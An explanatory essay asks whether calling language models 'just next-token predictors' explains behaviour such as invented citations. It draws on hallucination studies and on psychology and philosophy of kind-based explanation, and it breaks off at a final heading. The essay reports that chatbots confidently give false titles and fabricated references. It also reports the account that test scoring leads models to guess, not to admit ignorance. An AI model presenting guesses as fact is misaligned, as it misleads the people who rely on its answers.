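# Kind-Based Formal Explanation and the Claim That Language Models Are "Just Next-Token Predictors"

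## The claim and the vocabulary needed to assess it

A formal explanation says why a thing has some property by saying what kind of thing it is, as in "it has four legs because it is a dog". People now often give this kind of explanation for the behaviour of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. For example, if someone asks why a chatbot cited a work that does not exist, the reply might be "because it is just a next-token predictor". Roughly, a next-token predictor is a program that uses the text so far to work out which word or piece of a word is likely to come next.

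Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) give an example of the behaviour in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. In May 2025 they asked three chatbots for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation. ChatGPT gave "Boosting, Online Algorithms, and Other Topics in Machine Learning" (Carnegie Mellon University, 2002), DeepSeek gave "Algebraic Methods in Interactive Machine Learning" (Harvard, 2005), and Llama gave "Efficient Algorithms for Learning and Playing Games" (MIT, 2007). All three titles and years are wrong; the dissertation dates from 2001. None of the chatbots searched the web, so the answers came from the models alone. Researchers call plausible falsehoods like these hallucinations.

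Such references reach print. The Decoder's *AI-hallucinated citations are creeping into papers that shape clinical guidelines, researchers warn* reports an audit in The Lancet by Maxim Topaz of Columbia University and colleagues, who checked 97.1 million references in biomedical papers and found 4,046 whose titles appeared in none of four large databases. The rate rose from about four per 10,000 papers in 2023 to 56.9 per 10,000 in early 2026. A missing title does not prove that a chatbot made it up, and the team allows that paper mills (businesses that sell fake papers) and changes in indexing could also play a part. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (2026) therefore treats the rate of unmatched citations from before language models as ordinary error and attributes only the excess to hallucination. AI hallucinations also appear in court documents. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin has collected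 1,600 examples from 35 countries, according to The Straits Times' *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026).

### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words, parts of words or symbols. For example, "strawberry" may reach the model as "str", "aw" and "berry". The example comes from *Deflating Deflationism* (Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues, 2025), a paper on arguments against ascribing minds to language models.

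The model proper is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Its input is the tokens so far, and its output is a probability for every token that could come next. Suppose the text so far is the question "In what year did Adam Kalai finish his dissertation?" and the network returns the following figures, which are imaginary and treat each year as a single token:

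| Possible next token | Probability |
| --- | --- |
| 2002 | 0.35 |
| 2001 | 0.25 |
| 2005 | 0.15 |
| I | 0.10 |
| all other tokens together | 0.15 |

The network produces only this list, and separate, much simpler software picks a token from it. If the software always takes the most probable token (greedy decoding), the answer is 2002 every time. Chatbots usually sample instead, which means the software draws a token at random in proportion to the probabilities. Out of a hundred runs, about 35 would give 2002 and about 25 would give the correct year, 2001. Either way, the user sees a single year and not the probability the network gave it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reserves the word "model" for the network and calls the network plus the software around it a language model system. A chatbot is a system in this sense.

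Longer answers come from repetition. The software adds the chosen token to the text and runs the network again on the result, which is what "autoregressive" means. If the draw in the example falls on "I", the next list might give 0.60 to "don't", and the one after that 0.95 to "know". The probability of a whole answer is the product of the steps:

P(w₁, w₂, w₃ | question) = P(w₁ | question) × P(w₂ | question, w₁) × P(w₃ | question, w₁, w₂)

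Here that comes to 0.10 × 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.057, so this imaginary model would begin its answer with "I don't know" about six times in a hundred.

The probabilities come from training, which developers carry out in stages. In pretraining, the network receives passages from an enormous collection of existing text, with the next token hidden, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. The training procedure then calculates a penalty, usually the negative natural logarithm of the probability the network gave to the correct token. The penalty is 0.69 if that probability was one half, 1.39 if it was one quarter, and close to zero if it was nearly one. The procedure shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have reduced the penalty, then repeats the process with more text.

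Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text rather than answering questions. In The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"* (2026), Kelsey Piper typed "who was the president in 1880" into the base version of GPT-2, an early and weak OpenAI model. The model continued the sentence instead of naming the president, describing an imaginary one who resigned under fire and won election to Congress in 1887. As Piper points out, questions in ordinary text are usually not followed by their answers.

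Post-training turns a base model into a chatbot. Developers typically begin by training the model on examples of instructions paired with good responses. They then use reinforcement learning, in which the model produces whole answers and the training procedure raises the probability of token sequences that earn a high reward. The reward can come from human feedback, where people compare answers and the kind they prefer scores higher. For problems such as sums or computer programs, it can also come from software that checks whether the answer is correct. Piper lists accuracy, user satisfaction and the refusal of some requests among the things companies reward.

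After all this training, the network still outputs a probability for each possible next token, but those probabilities no longer reflect only the patterns in existing text. Someone who calls a system a "next-token predictor" may therefore be referring to what it outputs or to how it learned.

### Three explanations of one invented reference

A mechanistic explanation of ChatGPT's false title cites the parts and causes that produced it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) requires such an explanation to identify the components of a mechanism, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they produce the phenomenon. Researchers test the explanation by intervention, which means altering one part and seeing what happens to the outcome.

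In *Where Fake Citations Are Made*, Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) had nine models write 108,000 references from memory and checked the author, title, year, venue and identifier of each. Author names were wrong most often. In one of the models, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, they then looked for individual neurons (single units of the network) whose activity was associated with errors in a particular field. Amplifying those neurons produced more errors and suppressing them produced fewer, while switching off random neurons did not reduce errors. They also trained simple detectors on the network's internal activity. A detector that could spot a false author name did little better than chance on titles or years, so inventing a reference may involve several different faults. These neurons are only part of the mechanism, and a full account of ChatGPT's answer would also have to trace how the network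 came to favour "Boosting" over every other way to start a title.

A teleological explanation cites a purpose or function. *People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (2024) gives the pattern as "x happened in order to bring about y". Part of Kalai and colleagues' explanation of hallucination fits this pattern. Most tests of language models award one point for a correct answer and none for a wrong answer, a blank or "I don't know". A guess with a 35% chance of being right therefore earns 0.35 points on average, while admitting ignorance earns none, so developers who tune their models to do well on such tests may well end up with models that guess. On this account, ChatGPT produced a title because doing so serves the purpose of scoring well. That purpose comes from the developers and their tests, and the explanation does not assume that ChatGPT wants anything.

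The formal explanation is that ChatGPT invented the title because it is a next-token predictor. This mentions no component and no goal. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, uses the example of why a pen contains ink. The formal explanation is that it is a pen, and pens contain ink. The teleological explanation is that pens are for writing, which requires ink.

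This form of explanation goes back to Aristotle, who distinguished four kinds of answer to a why-question: the material, efficient, final and formal causes. The formal cause is the properties that make a thing what it is, such as the roundness of a tyre. Lombrozo, in *The structure and function of explanations* (2006), links it to what psychologists call formal explanation, which explains a thing's property by citing the kind it belongs to. People accept such explanations only for properties that have what psychologists call a principled connection to the kind.

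A formal explanation appeals to a thing's category, so it gives the same answer for every member of that category. But language models differ in how often they invent references. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, asked ten commercial models for scholarly references and looked the results up in three databases. The share that failed the check ranged from 11.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5-mini to 56.8% for Anthropic's Haiku 4.5. (The method somewhat overstates the problem, since a second check with web search found that 8 of 75 references classed as hallucinated were real.) All ten models output next-token probabilities, so that label cannot explain a fivefold difference between them, though it might explain why they all invent references. Mechanistic and teleological explanations could in principle also explain the difference, because the models have different parameters and were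 trained differently.

### Who makes the claim, and what they use it for

Critics of chatbots say that large language models (LLMs) just predict the next token, and *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* (Grzankowski, Downes and Forber, 2024) describes this view as popular among AI modelers too. The paper quotes the AI researcher Murray Shanahan, who wrote in 2024 that it is "an engineering fact that this is what an LLM does". But he was not dismissing LLMs, since he went on to call it noteworthy that next-token prediction is enough to solve reasoning problems the model has not seen before.

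The dispute is mostly about the word "just". Grzankowski, Downes and Forber agree that developers build and train language models with next-token prediction, but they argue that anyone who describes the models only in those terms misses important explanations of what they do. They also think the description affects practical attitudes. Someone convinced that a chatbot only predicts tokens will find it hard to see how such systems could threaten humanity, or how a biased answer could be the chatbot's fault.

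Philosophers have also examined the claim as an argument about minds. *Deflating Deflationism* sets out a version in which next-token prediction fully explains why a chatbot appears to assert something, so there is no need to suppose that it has a belief. Grzankowski, Keeling and colleagues consider debunking arguments of this type a powerful but not conclusive challenge to full-blown claims of machine mentality.

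The claim tends to be blunter in the press. Tyler Austin Harper wrote in The Atlantic in June 2025 that these systems write by "making statistically informed guesses about which lexical item is likely to follow another". Piper's column replies that this is false of ChatGPT because of everything that happens after pretraining. A reader commented that language models are next-token predictors at every stage of production, and that fine-tuning merely shifts the distribution. Both can point to something true, because Piper is talking about how the systems learned and the reader about what they output. The February 2026 Astral Codex Ten blog essay *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* discusses the same exchange and argues that the "just" claim confuses the process that shaped a system with how the system works inside.

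People use the claim in three ways, and evidence that supports one use may not support another. One use is to explain errors, such as the one about Kalai's dissertation. For that explanation to work, being a next-token predictor has to make such errors more likely, and we should be able to say which errors it does not explain.

People also use the category "next-token predictor" to explain abilities. Shanahan's remark about reasoning problems suggests this kind of explanation, in which a model solves the problem by predicting well enough. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber doubt that the category explains much about abilities. They imagine one system trained to answer questions about baseball and another trained to give baking advice. Both predict next tokens, but that fact alone doesn't clearly explain why the first is good at saying who pitched no-hitters in the 1970s and poor at saying how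 to whisk an egg.

People also use the claim to rule out abilities. Harper wrote that language models "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything at all. The "cannot" needs a much stronger premise than an explanation of errors does. The premise has to be that nothing with this kind of output, or nothing that learned in this way, could have the ability. It is not enough that next-token predictors often get things wrong, or that existing ones lack the ability.

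## How people explain a property by naming a kind

All three uses of the claim rely on a link between a kind of thing and a property of its members, and people do not treat all such links alike. Most dogs have four legs, and a large share wear collars. Yet "because it is a dog" is a good explanation of why an animal has four legs and a poor one of why it wears a collar. The psychologists Prasada and Dillingham (2006) built a theory on this difference in *Principled and statistical connections in common sense conception*.

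### Principled and statistical connections

According to Prasada and Dillingham, people think of a dog as having four legs by virtue of being a dog. They call this link between a property and a kind a principled connection. People do not think of being brown this way, although many dogs are brown. When a property is merely common in a kind, as red is among barns, the link is a statistical connection.

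Prasada and Dillingham concluded from six experiments that a principled connection between a kind and a property leads people to expect members of the kind to generally have the property, to accept the kind as an explanation of the property, and to think that members ought to have it. In 2009 they proposed that this happens because people see the property as an aspect of being that kind of thing. For example, people see having a roof, but not being red, as part of being a barn.

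A principled connection is weaker than a logical one, since a dog that loses a leg is still a dog. It also differs from a causal connection. Something causes deer ticks to carry Lyme disease, but nothing is wrong with a deer tick that doesn't carry it. The tick example comes from *The development of principled connections and kind representations* (Haward, Wagner and colleagues, 2018), which also notes that a principled property need not belong to most members of a kind. "Ducks lay eggs" expresses a principled connection even though drakes and ducklings lay none. People expect only mature females to lay eggs, and they would think something was wrong with one that never did.

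Psychologists distinguish the two connections by asking people to judge sentences. The table gives four of these tests, each filled in with a principled property.

| Diagnostic | Dogs | Watches | Barns |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Formal explanation | It has four legs because it is a dog. | It tells time because it is a watch. | It has a roof because it is a barn. |
| "By virtue of" | Dogs, by virtue of being dogs, have four legs. | Watches, by virtue of being watches, tell time. | Barns, by virtue of being barns, have roofs. |
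| "Supposed to" | Dogs are supposed to have four legs. | Watches are supposed to tell time. | Barns are supposed to have roofs. |
| Something wrong | Something is wrong with a dog that lacks four legs. | Something is wrong with a watch that does not tell time. | Something is wrong with a barn that has no roof. |

All of these sound right. They sound odd when the property is only common in the kind, such as wearing a collar for dogs, having a round face for watches or being red for barns. For example, "Something is wrong with a barn that is not red" is false. Also, "A barn has a roof" can be a statement about barns in general, but most people hear "A barn is red" as a remark about one particular barn.

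### Is it only a matter of how common the property is?

Haward and colleagues' first experiment, with 76 children aged four to seven and 36 adults, tested whether principled properties are just very common ones. In a picture book, some children saw, for example, a cow with four legs and answered whether most cows have four legs. They then saw a cow with three legs, and the experimenter asked whether there was something wrong with it. Other children saw a round plate followed by a square one.

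Participants said that something was wrong on 68% of trials when the missing property was principled and on 8% when it was statistical. Four-year-olds distinguished the two types as sharply as adults did. Almost everyone had agreed that most members of each kind had the property, but "most" covers a wide range, so the researchers asked another 45 adults to estimate percentages. The estimates averaged 91% for principled properties and 70% for statistical ones. The researchers then compared three properties of each type with similar estimates, such as flying for birds and being yellow for school buses, and the gap hardly changed (67% against 9%). This comparison used only six properties, but Prasada and Dillingham had also found the difference with frequency held constant.

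Statements about purpose follow a similar pattern. People park cars as often as they drive them, but "cars are for driving" sounds true and "cars are for parking" sounds false. Korman and Khemlani (2020), in *Teleological generics*, attribute the difference to principled connections.

### What people say when asked why

In Prasada and Dillingham's work, adults rated explanations that the experimenters supplied. To learn what explanations people would give themselves, Haward and colleagues had 115 children aged four to seven and 40 adults explain properties aloud in their second experiment.

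In each trial, participants saw two things of the same kind, along with a short story. In one story, two friends leave their watches on their towels at the beach and the wind blows the watches into the sand. The experimenter then asked why both watches tell time and why both have sand in them. The question about the sand was a control, and people nearly always answered it with a cause, such as the wind. The question about telling time was the test question. For half the participants, all the test questions were about principled properties like this one, and for the other half they were about statistical properties, such as why two plates are round.

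The researchers sorted the answers into formal, causal, functional and statistical explanations. They did not count "because they tell time" as an explanation. Participants gave formal explanations on 61% of trials for principled properties and 44% for statistical properties. Adults gave them more often than children did, both for principled properties (81% against 54%) and for statistical properties (61% against 39%).

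The 61% fits the theory, though it is lower than one might expect, because a principled connection permits a formal explanation without requiring one. A child can instead answer that watches tell time "so they can know what time it is". The 44% was surprising because Prasada and Dillingham had suggested that only principled connections license formal explanations, yet people were saying that plates are round because they are plates. Haward and colleagues rejected the idea that children of this age are still learning the distinction, because adults gave even more of these answers and children in the first experiment had separated the same properties without trouble.

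They suggest that a formal explanation can serve two purposes. One is to identify the relevant kind. Any object belongs to several kinds. A red barn, for example, is also a building, and someone who asks why it is red may not know which kind the colour goes with. The answer "Because it is a barn" identifies barns, rather than buildings in general, as the kind that redness goes with, but it does not explain why barns are red. A formal explanation can serve this purpose for any property that is typical of a kind, whichever type of connection is involved.

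Naming the kind can also explain the property itself, by presenting it as an aspect of being that kind of thing. This works only if the connection between the kind and the property is principled. On this view, "Because it is a barn" explains why a building has a roof, because having a roof is part of being a barn.

Haward and colleagues think their questions may have encouraged people to answer by naming the kind. The experimenter asked about two objects together and called them "these", which left the participant to supply the name. The researchers predicted that people would give fewer formal explanations if asked about a single object by name, as in "why is this school bus yellow?" They had not tested this, so their account of the 44% is still a conjecture.

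If the conjecture is right, people's readiness to say "because it is a K" is weak evidence that they see a principled connection. Someone who says that a chatbot invented a reference because it is a next-token predictor may only be identifying the relevant kind. Identifying the kind is useful, because a library catalogue is also a computer program that supplies titles, and it doesn't make them up. The listener learns that the problem is associated with language models and not with software in general, but still has to find out why language models invent references.

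### What listeners infer from a formal explanation

A formal explanation also affects the person who hears it. Haward, Carey and Prasada (2021) showed this in *The Formal Structure of Kind Representations*, using invented kinds so participants could not rely on what they already knew. They recruited 510 American adults online and analysed the answers of the 445 who passed attention checks.

Participants saw a picture of, for example, a furry animal called a blick. One group read that it has fur because it is a blick. Three other groups read sentences that also signal a principled connection, such as "having fur is part of being a blick". For comparison, a fifth group read that almost all blicks have fur, and a sixth read only that the animal has fur and is a blick. Everyone then saw a blick without fur and rated whether something was wrong with it, from −3 (definitely not) to 3 (definitely).

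| What participants had read | Mean rating | Share who thought something was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A blick, by virtue of being a blick, has fur. | 1.46 | 86% |
| Blicks, by virtue of being blicks, have fur. | 1.22 | 78% |
| Having fur is part of being a blick. | 1.21 | 84% |
| It has fur because it is a blick. | 0.80 | 68% |
| It has fur, and it is a blick. | 0.03 | 51% |
| Almost all blicks have fur. | −0.09 | 51% |

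Learning that almost all blicks have fur had no more effect than learning nothing about the link between blicks and fur. Reading the formal explanation did have an effect, although it gives no information about how many blicks have fur or what happens to one without it. Haward and colleagues take this as evidence that the diagnostics belong together in people's minds, so that someone who learns that a property passes one expects it to pass the others. If people instead learned each fact separately for each familiar kind, the wording should have made no difference.

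The formal explanation had the smallest effect of the four signals, though only its difference from the top row was statistically reliable. This makes sense if people use formal explanations loosely, as the 2018 experiment suggests. Haward and colleagues also mention research by Vasilyeva and Lombrozo on explanations such as "he is poorly paid because he is an immigrant". People accept this explanation when they think immigrants' position in society leads to low pay, and that position has little to do with what it is to be an immigrant.

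A person who keeps hearing that chatbots make things up because they are next-token predictors may come to see making things up as part of what such a system is, even though the explanation offers no evidence for so large a conclusion. This prediction extrapolates from the experiment, which used imaginary animals and objects with properties such as fur and handles.

### How good people think these explanations are

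The fact that people give formal explanations readily does not mean that they think highly of them. Vasilyeva, Wilkenfeld and Lombrozo (2017), in *Contextual utility affects the perceived quality of explanations*, had 412 people rate explanations from 1 (very bad) to 9 (very good). The explanations concerned 16 imaginary organisms and artefacts. One was the glenta, an ocean microorganism that rises to the surface during the day. Participants first read that light-seeking photoreceptors control its motion and that time at the surface helps it replenish its oxygen. They then saw one of four answers to the question of why a particular specimen rises:

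| Type of explanation | Why the specimen rises to the surface during the day | Mean rating, all items of this type |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Teleological | Rising helps it replenish its oxygen. | 7.2 |
| Mechanistic | Its light-seeking photoreceptors make it rise. | 7.1 |
| Formal | It is a glenta, and glentas rise during the day. | 3.6 |
| Circular | Some things can rise to the surface. | 1.9 |

So people thought the formal explanation better than an empty one but far worse than an explanation that gave a mechanism or a function.

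The study's main aim was to test whether ratings depend on what a person needs the explanation for. Some participants knew they would next have to predict whether a hidden organism also rises to the surface, and their only clue would be whether it was a glenta. They rated formal explanations 4.03 on average. The average was 3.64 among participants whose clue would be the organism's inner workings, 3.52 among those whose clue would be its needs, and 3.04 among those with no prediction to make. Mechanistic and teleological explanations were also rated higher when they matched the task.

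The effect on formal explanations was small and did not clearly replicate. In a second experiment, 496 people imagined working as museum assistants. Those who had to decide which exhibits belonged together rated formal explanations at 3.88, against 3.80 and 3.43 for people with other tasks, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Vasilyeva and colleagues speculate that arranging a museum was too indirect a way to make people think about categories. Even in the first experiment, when the task favoured formal explanations, people rated them more than three points lower than the other two types.

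Vasilyeva and colleagues caution that participants had never encountered glentas before, so they could not know whether rising to the surface has a principled connection to being a glenta or is merely common among glentas. Participants had to work that out before the formal explanation could satisfy them, whereas the description had already given them the mechanism and the function. People might well rate a formal explanation higher when it names a familiar kind, as in "because it is a dog."

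This may partly explain why the adults in the 2018 experiment gave formal explanations so freely. They knew cows and watches well, they knew the study was designed mainly for young children, and they had not read an account of how the thing works right before answering. Most people who hear the term "next-token predictor" are probably more like the participants who read about glentas, because they have a name for the kind but little idea of which properties go with it.

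If the effect of the task is real, it suggests who would find the explanation useful. Someone who has caught one chatbot inventing references can use the fact that another is also a next-token predictor to decide whether to check its references too. A developer who wants to stop the chatbot from inventing references needs to know about the mechanisms behind it.

### Generics

The second half of the formal explanation about the glenta, "glentas rise during the day", is a generic, a general statement about a kind that tolerates exceptions. *Generalizing About Striking Properties*, a study of four- and five-year-olds, gives the example of a cat without whiskers, which should not make a child stop believing that cats have whiskers. The same cat would make "all cats have whiskers" false. Generics don't mean "most" either, since people accept that ticks carry Lyme disease even though only a small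 percentage do.

A generic sentence doesn't show which type of connection lies behind it. "Barns have roofs" and "barns are red" have the same form, and people accept both. In a second experiment with 476 other adults, Haward, Carey and Prasada asked how true "blicks have fur" was after each of the six introductions. Nearly everyone judged it true after every introduction, including those who had read only that one furry animal was a blick. So a person can agree that next-token predictors make things up and still have no reason to think they do so because they are next-token predictors.

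Generics can also lead people to overestimate how common a property is. Cimpian, Brandone and Gelman (2010), in *Generic statements require little evidence for acceptance but have powerful implications*, ran four experiments on imaginary animals such as lorches. When participants read that lorches have purple feathers, they inferred that nearly all lorches have them. But when participants instead learned what share of lorches had purple feathers and judged whether the generic was true, many accepted it even when the share was low. When only 10% of lorches had the feathers, 55% of participants still accepted the statement if the text had described the feathers as distinctive or dangerous.

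A claim can therefore become stronger as it passes from one person to the next. Brandone, Gelman and Hedglen (2015) use the example of "parrots carry psittacosis", a disease that people can catch from birds. A listener would reasonably assume that most parrots have it, although the speaker may have been willing to say this even if far fewer did.

Something similar could happen with chatbots. Even the most accurate model in Naser's test had a failure rate of 11.4%. If the lorch results carry over, that rate might be enough for some people to accept "chatbot references are fake", and someone who heard only that sentence might conclude that nearly all chatbot references are fake. It is uncertain whether the effect extends to chatbots, which are neither animals nor social groups. Cella, Marchak and colleagues (2022) noted in *Generic Language for Social and Animal Kinds* that researchers had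 established the effect for imaginary animals but knew little about whether it holds for social groups.

People might accept such a statement more easily because false references do harm. *When Do Generics Feel Justifiable?* describes a well-known hypothesis that people readily generalise about properties with serious consequences, especially harmful ones, because avoiding a harmless animal is safer than approaching a dangerous one. Mirabile, van Rooij and Schulz (2024), in *The role of impact on the meaning of generic sentences*, confirmed in three experiments that danger makes people more willing to accept a generic, but concluded that earlier work may have overestimated the effect.

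Writers can avoid some of this by reporting results in the past tense. In the study *Generics in science communication*, readers thought generic scientific conclusions applied more widely than past-tense ones and were less credible. So "the models invented references" is a safer way to report a test than "language models invent references", and readers may be more inclined to believe it.

### The diagnostics applied to next-token predictors

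The same tests can be applied to two sentences about language models. The verdicts below are not experimental results, so readers may hear the sentences differently.

The first sentence, "next-token predictors assign probabilities to possible next tokens", passes every test. A language model does this by virtue of being a next-token predictor, it is supposed to do it, and something would be badly wrong with one that did not. "Because it is a next-token predictor" is also an acceptable answer to why it does so. However, the name practically contains the property, so the answer is not much better than "because they tell time", which Haward and colleagues did not count as an explanation.

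The second sentence, "next-token predictors invent references", gives mixed results. Many people find it natural to say that ChatGPT invented a title because it is a next-token predictor, but people also say that plates are round because they are plates, so this test is weak evidence. "A next-token predictor invents references" can be heard as a statement about the whole kind, which counts slightly in favour of a principled connection. The other tests count against one. It sounds wrong to say that next-token predictors are supposed to invent references. There is also nothing wrong with a next-token predictor that gives the correct title of Adam Kalai's dissertation or answers "I don't know". This last test deserves the most weight because, in the 2018 study, it separated the two connections far more sharply than the explanations did.

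Haward, Carey and Prasada suggest that the "ought" in these tests concerns completeness rather than what is good or useful. They observe that people can speak of a perfect crime or a perfect villain. A villain who never harmed anyone would be lacking something as a villain, so an undesirable property could pass the test. The badness of inventing references is therefore not enough to explain why that property does not seem to pass.

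Failing the test does not rule out a link between next-token prediction and invented references. The case may be like deer ticks and Lyme disease, where the generic is true and there is a real causal link. But "because it is a deer tick" does not fully explain why a particular tick carries the disease, since it leaves out how ticks pick it up. Similarly, "because it is a next-token predictor" would need an account of how predicting tokens leads to false titles.

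Some critics of language models would judge the second sentence differently. They might believe that a next-token predictor makes up everything it writes and is right only by luck. If a chatbot then cited only real works for years, they might say that it could no longer be just a next-token predictor. For them, making things up is part of being a next-token predictor, so the connection is principled. The diagnostics reveal this difference in how people think about the kind, but not whose idea of it fits existing systems.

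## When membership of a kind explains and when it does not

Lombrozo reports that people find "because it is a carrot" a reasonable answer to why a carrot is crunchy, but philosophers disagree about whether being a carrot explains the crunch. Some hold that naming the kind is a complete answer to one sort of question. Others hold that the name stands in for a cause that carrots share, and sceptics think the name is only a hint about where to look for an explanation.

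### Naming the kind as a complete answer

*Normality Judgments*, a philosophy dissertation (Lavin 2019), defends the view that naming a kind can be a full explanation. Lavin begins with Aristotle's observation that being a carpenter explains why someone is building a house and being a musician does not, even if the same person is both. What we can explain about a thing depends on how we describe it. For example, suppose Marisol is shaping clay. As a potter she is making a pot, as a warm body she is heating the room, and as the owner of a small business she is producing stock. Each description explains only one of these activities.

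Lavin then separates two questions that people ask in nearly the same words. Someone who asks why an animal has ultraviolet vision may want to know why this particular animal has it, or why animals of its kind do. "Because it is a bee" answers the question about this animal. The question about bees needs another answer, such as that ultraviolet vision lets them detect patterns on flowers. According to Lavin, the answer about the individual is complete without the answer about bees, and it has this form:

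- Bees normally have ultraviolet vision.
- This animal is a bee.
- That is why this animal has ultraviolet vision.

A speaker in conversation needs to give only one of the first two lines, because the listener can supply the other. The pattern resembles Hempel and Oppenheim's 1948 model of scientific explanation, in which a law and a fact about the particular case together entail what happened. For example, a bouncy ball cannot travel faster than light because nothing with mass can. Lavin concedes that the argument about the bee is looser, since "normally" allows exceptions, but argues that if a law can explain a single case, other generalisations may also be able to.

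Not every generalisation about a kind explains why a member has a particular feature. If 27% of dogs had spotted coats, that would not explain why Fido has one. Even a generalisation without exceptions can fail to explain. If every justice of the US Supreme Court happened to have an odd social security number, being a justice still would not explain why any of them had one.

A sceptic can object that the real explanation is always a fact about the kind. Hammers have metal heads because they are for pounding, so "because it is a hammer" only points the listener to that fact. Lavin replies that this changes the question. A story about function or evolutionary history explains why penguins sit on their eggs, but no story about penguins explains why that bird over there is sitting on its eggs until we learn that it is a penguin.

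Explaining a property by naming the kind also rules out accident, which Lavin illustrates with dodgeball. Suppose the captains always pick the same child last. Perhaps the child had a broken arm last month, and two weeks ago both captains happened to dislike the child. The pattern then has no single explanation, and a small change would have broken it. But if the child is simply terrible at dodgeball, other captains would have made the same choice. Someone who says "because it is a K" claims that the property has a similarly stable source, but has not yet said what it is.

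A person who says that ChatGPT invented a title because it is a next-token predictor is at least denying that the error was a fluke, which is useful to someone who suspected a one-off fault. But the explanation depends on its first line, the claim about what next-token predictors normally do, and Lavin's account gives little help in checking that claim. Lavin defines a normal property as one that a thing has because it belongs to its kind. On this definition, we can't establish that red is normal for barns without already knowing whether being a barn explains a barn's redness, which is what we wanted to find out. Lavin acknowledges this limit, since the dissertation aims to analyse what such claims mean and offers no method for finding out which are true.

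### The kind as a stand-in for a shared cause

Causal accounts of kinds come closer to providing a method. Boyd (1991), in *Realism, Anti-Foundationalism and the Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, develops one from a problem in Locke's philosophy. Suppose that every sample of a substance so far has dissolved in water because of its microscopic structure. We have reason to expect the next sample to dissolve only if we have reason to think its structure is similar, and we would have no such reason if people had grouped the samples arbitrarily. Boyd concludes that a kind is fit for prediction and explanation only when its boundaries follow actual causes. Biologists therefore cannot define "gene" however they like, although the definition of "fish fork" can be largely arbitrary.

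In Boyd's view, many kinds are clusters of properties that tend to occur together because certain mechanisms keep them together, and their members need not all share one defining property. His main example is biological species. Members of a species resemble one another imperfectly in body and behaviour, and interbreeding helps to maintain the resemblance. An animal can lack some of the properties and still belong, and some populations fall between two species. If Boyd is right, "it has four legs because it is a dog" works as an explanation because the same processes of inheritance and development give dogs their legs, teeth and bark. The word "dog" is shorthand for those processes, even when the speaker knows nothing about them.

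Godman, Mallozzi and Papineau (2020), in *Essential Properties Are Super-Explanatory*, accept that kinds are complicated but argue that certain core properties typically unify them. They call these properties super-explanatory because each accounts for many of the features members share. Water is the standard example. People recognise it as a colourless, tasteless liquid that flows in rivers, and its composition, H₂O, helps explain why it behaves as it does.

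Papineau (2022), in *Swampman, teleosemantics and kind essences*, reports Peter Schulte's contrast between two descriptions of water, "H₂O" and "the liquid that covers 71% of the Earth". Both pick out water, but being made of H₂O molecules can explain why water has no colour, while covering 71% of the Earth does not. So a description can fit all and only the members of a kind without explaining any of the features they share.

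Philosophers also dispute whether the cause has to lie inside the members. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Kinds* defines an essence as a property or set of properties that is necessary and sufficient for belonging to a kind. Devitt (2021), in *Defending Intrinsic Biological Essentialism*, argues that the essence of a species is at least partly an inner, mostly genetic property, and that this is why membership of a species explains anything. *Does the anti-essentialist consensus about species rest on a mistake?* illustrates his argument with someone who asks why an animal has a hump and is told, "Because it's an Arabian camel." Devitt thinks this answer could not work unless camels had a partly inner essence. Nearly all philosophers of biology disagree with him about species, since they hold that an animal belongs to its species because of its ancestry.

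They can keep the explanation of the hump, however. A camel inherits the genes that produce a hump, so its ancestry can lead to the hump through those genes. Both sides can accept this causal account, but they disagree about whether the genes are part of what makes the animal a camel.

Craver (2009) raises a more serious difficulty for causal accounts in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*. He argues that we cannot decide which mechanisms define a kind without relying partly on convention. No two dogs develop in exactly the same way, so someone has to decide which differences matter before saying that all dogs share a mechanism. If people make that decision to suit their interests, whether a kind has a shared cause seems to depend on their interests too.

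Boyd's account allows for a reply, because it ties kinds to particular projects of prediction and explanation. Lavin's example of jade shows how this might work. The name "jade" covers two minerals, jadeite and nephrite. A jeweller may have no reason to separate them, but a geologist does, because each mineral behaves consistently in its own way. People choose which property to explain, but it is a matter of fact whether the stones they group together have that property for the same reason.

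Khalidi questions another part of Boyd's account, arguing that a kind's properties are causally connected but that a mechanism doesn't always keep them together. This correction doesn't change the main idea that naming a kind explains a property only if what makes a thing a member of that kind causes the property, directly or indirectly.

### Naming the kind as a hint

The sceptical position is that "because it is a K" belongs to the pragmatics of explanation, meaning that it helps a conversation along without explaining anything. In Lavin's example, Jayesh is at a zoo with Anita and asks why one of the puffins is so much taller than the others. Anita says that it is a penguin. "That explains it!" says Jayesh, but perhaps nothing has explained the bird's height. He was puzzled because he took the bird for a puffin, and Anita corrected him. In the same way, someone who wonders how a street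 performer can stand perfectly still stops wondering when they learn that the performer is a statue.

Lavin objects that Jayesh did learn something about the bird. Jayesh may already have known that penguins are taller than puffins, but he could not have applied this to a bird he had misidentified. The sceptic can answer that the general fact about penguins is the explanation and that Anita only showed Jayesh where to apply it. Lavin responds that a general fact about penguins explains nothing about a particular bird without the information that the bird is a penguin, so both belong to the explanation.

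The dispute is now partly about how to use the word "explanation". The sceptic and Lavin agree that Anita's remark was useful, that it leaves open why penguins are taller than puffins, and that answering that question requires a further account of function, history or causes. How useful the remark is depends on what the listener already knows. If Jayesh had known that the bird was a penguin and that penguins are tall, he would have learned nothing from "because it is a penguin".

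Even on Lavin's view, which is the most favorable to formal explanations, "because they are language models" does not answer the question of why language models invent references.

### Inner nature or outside constraints

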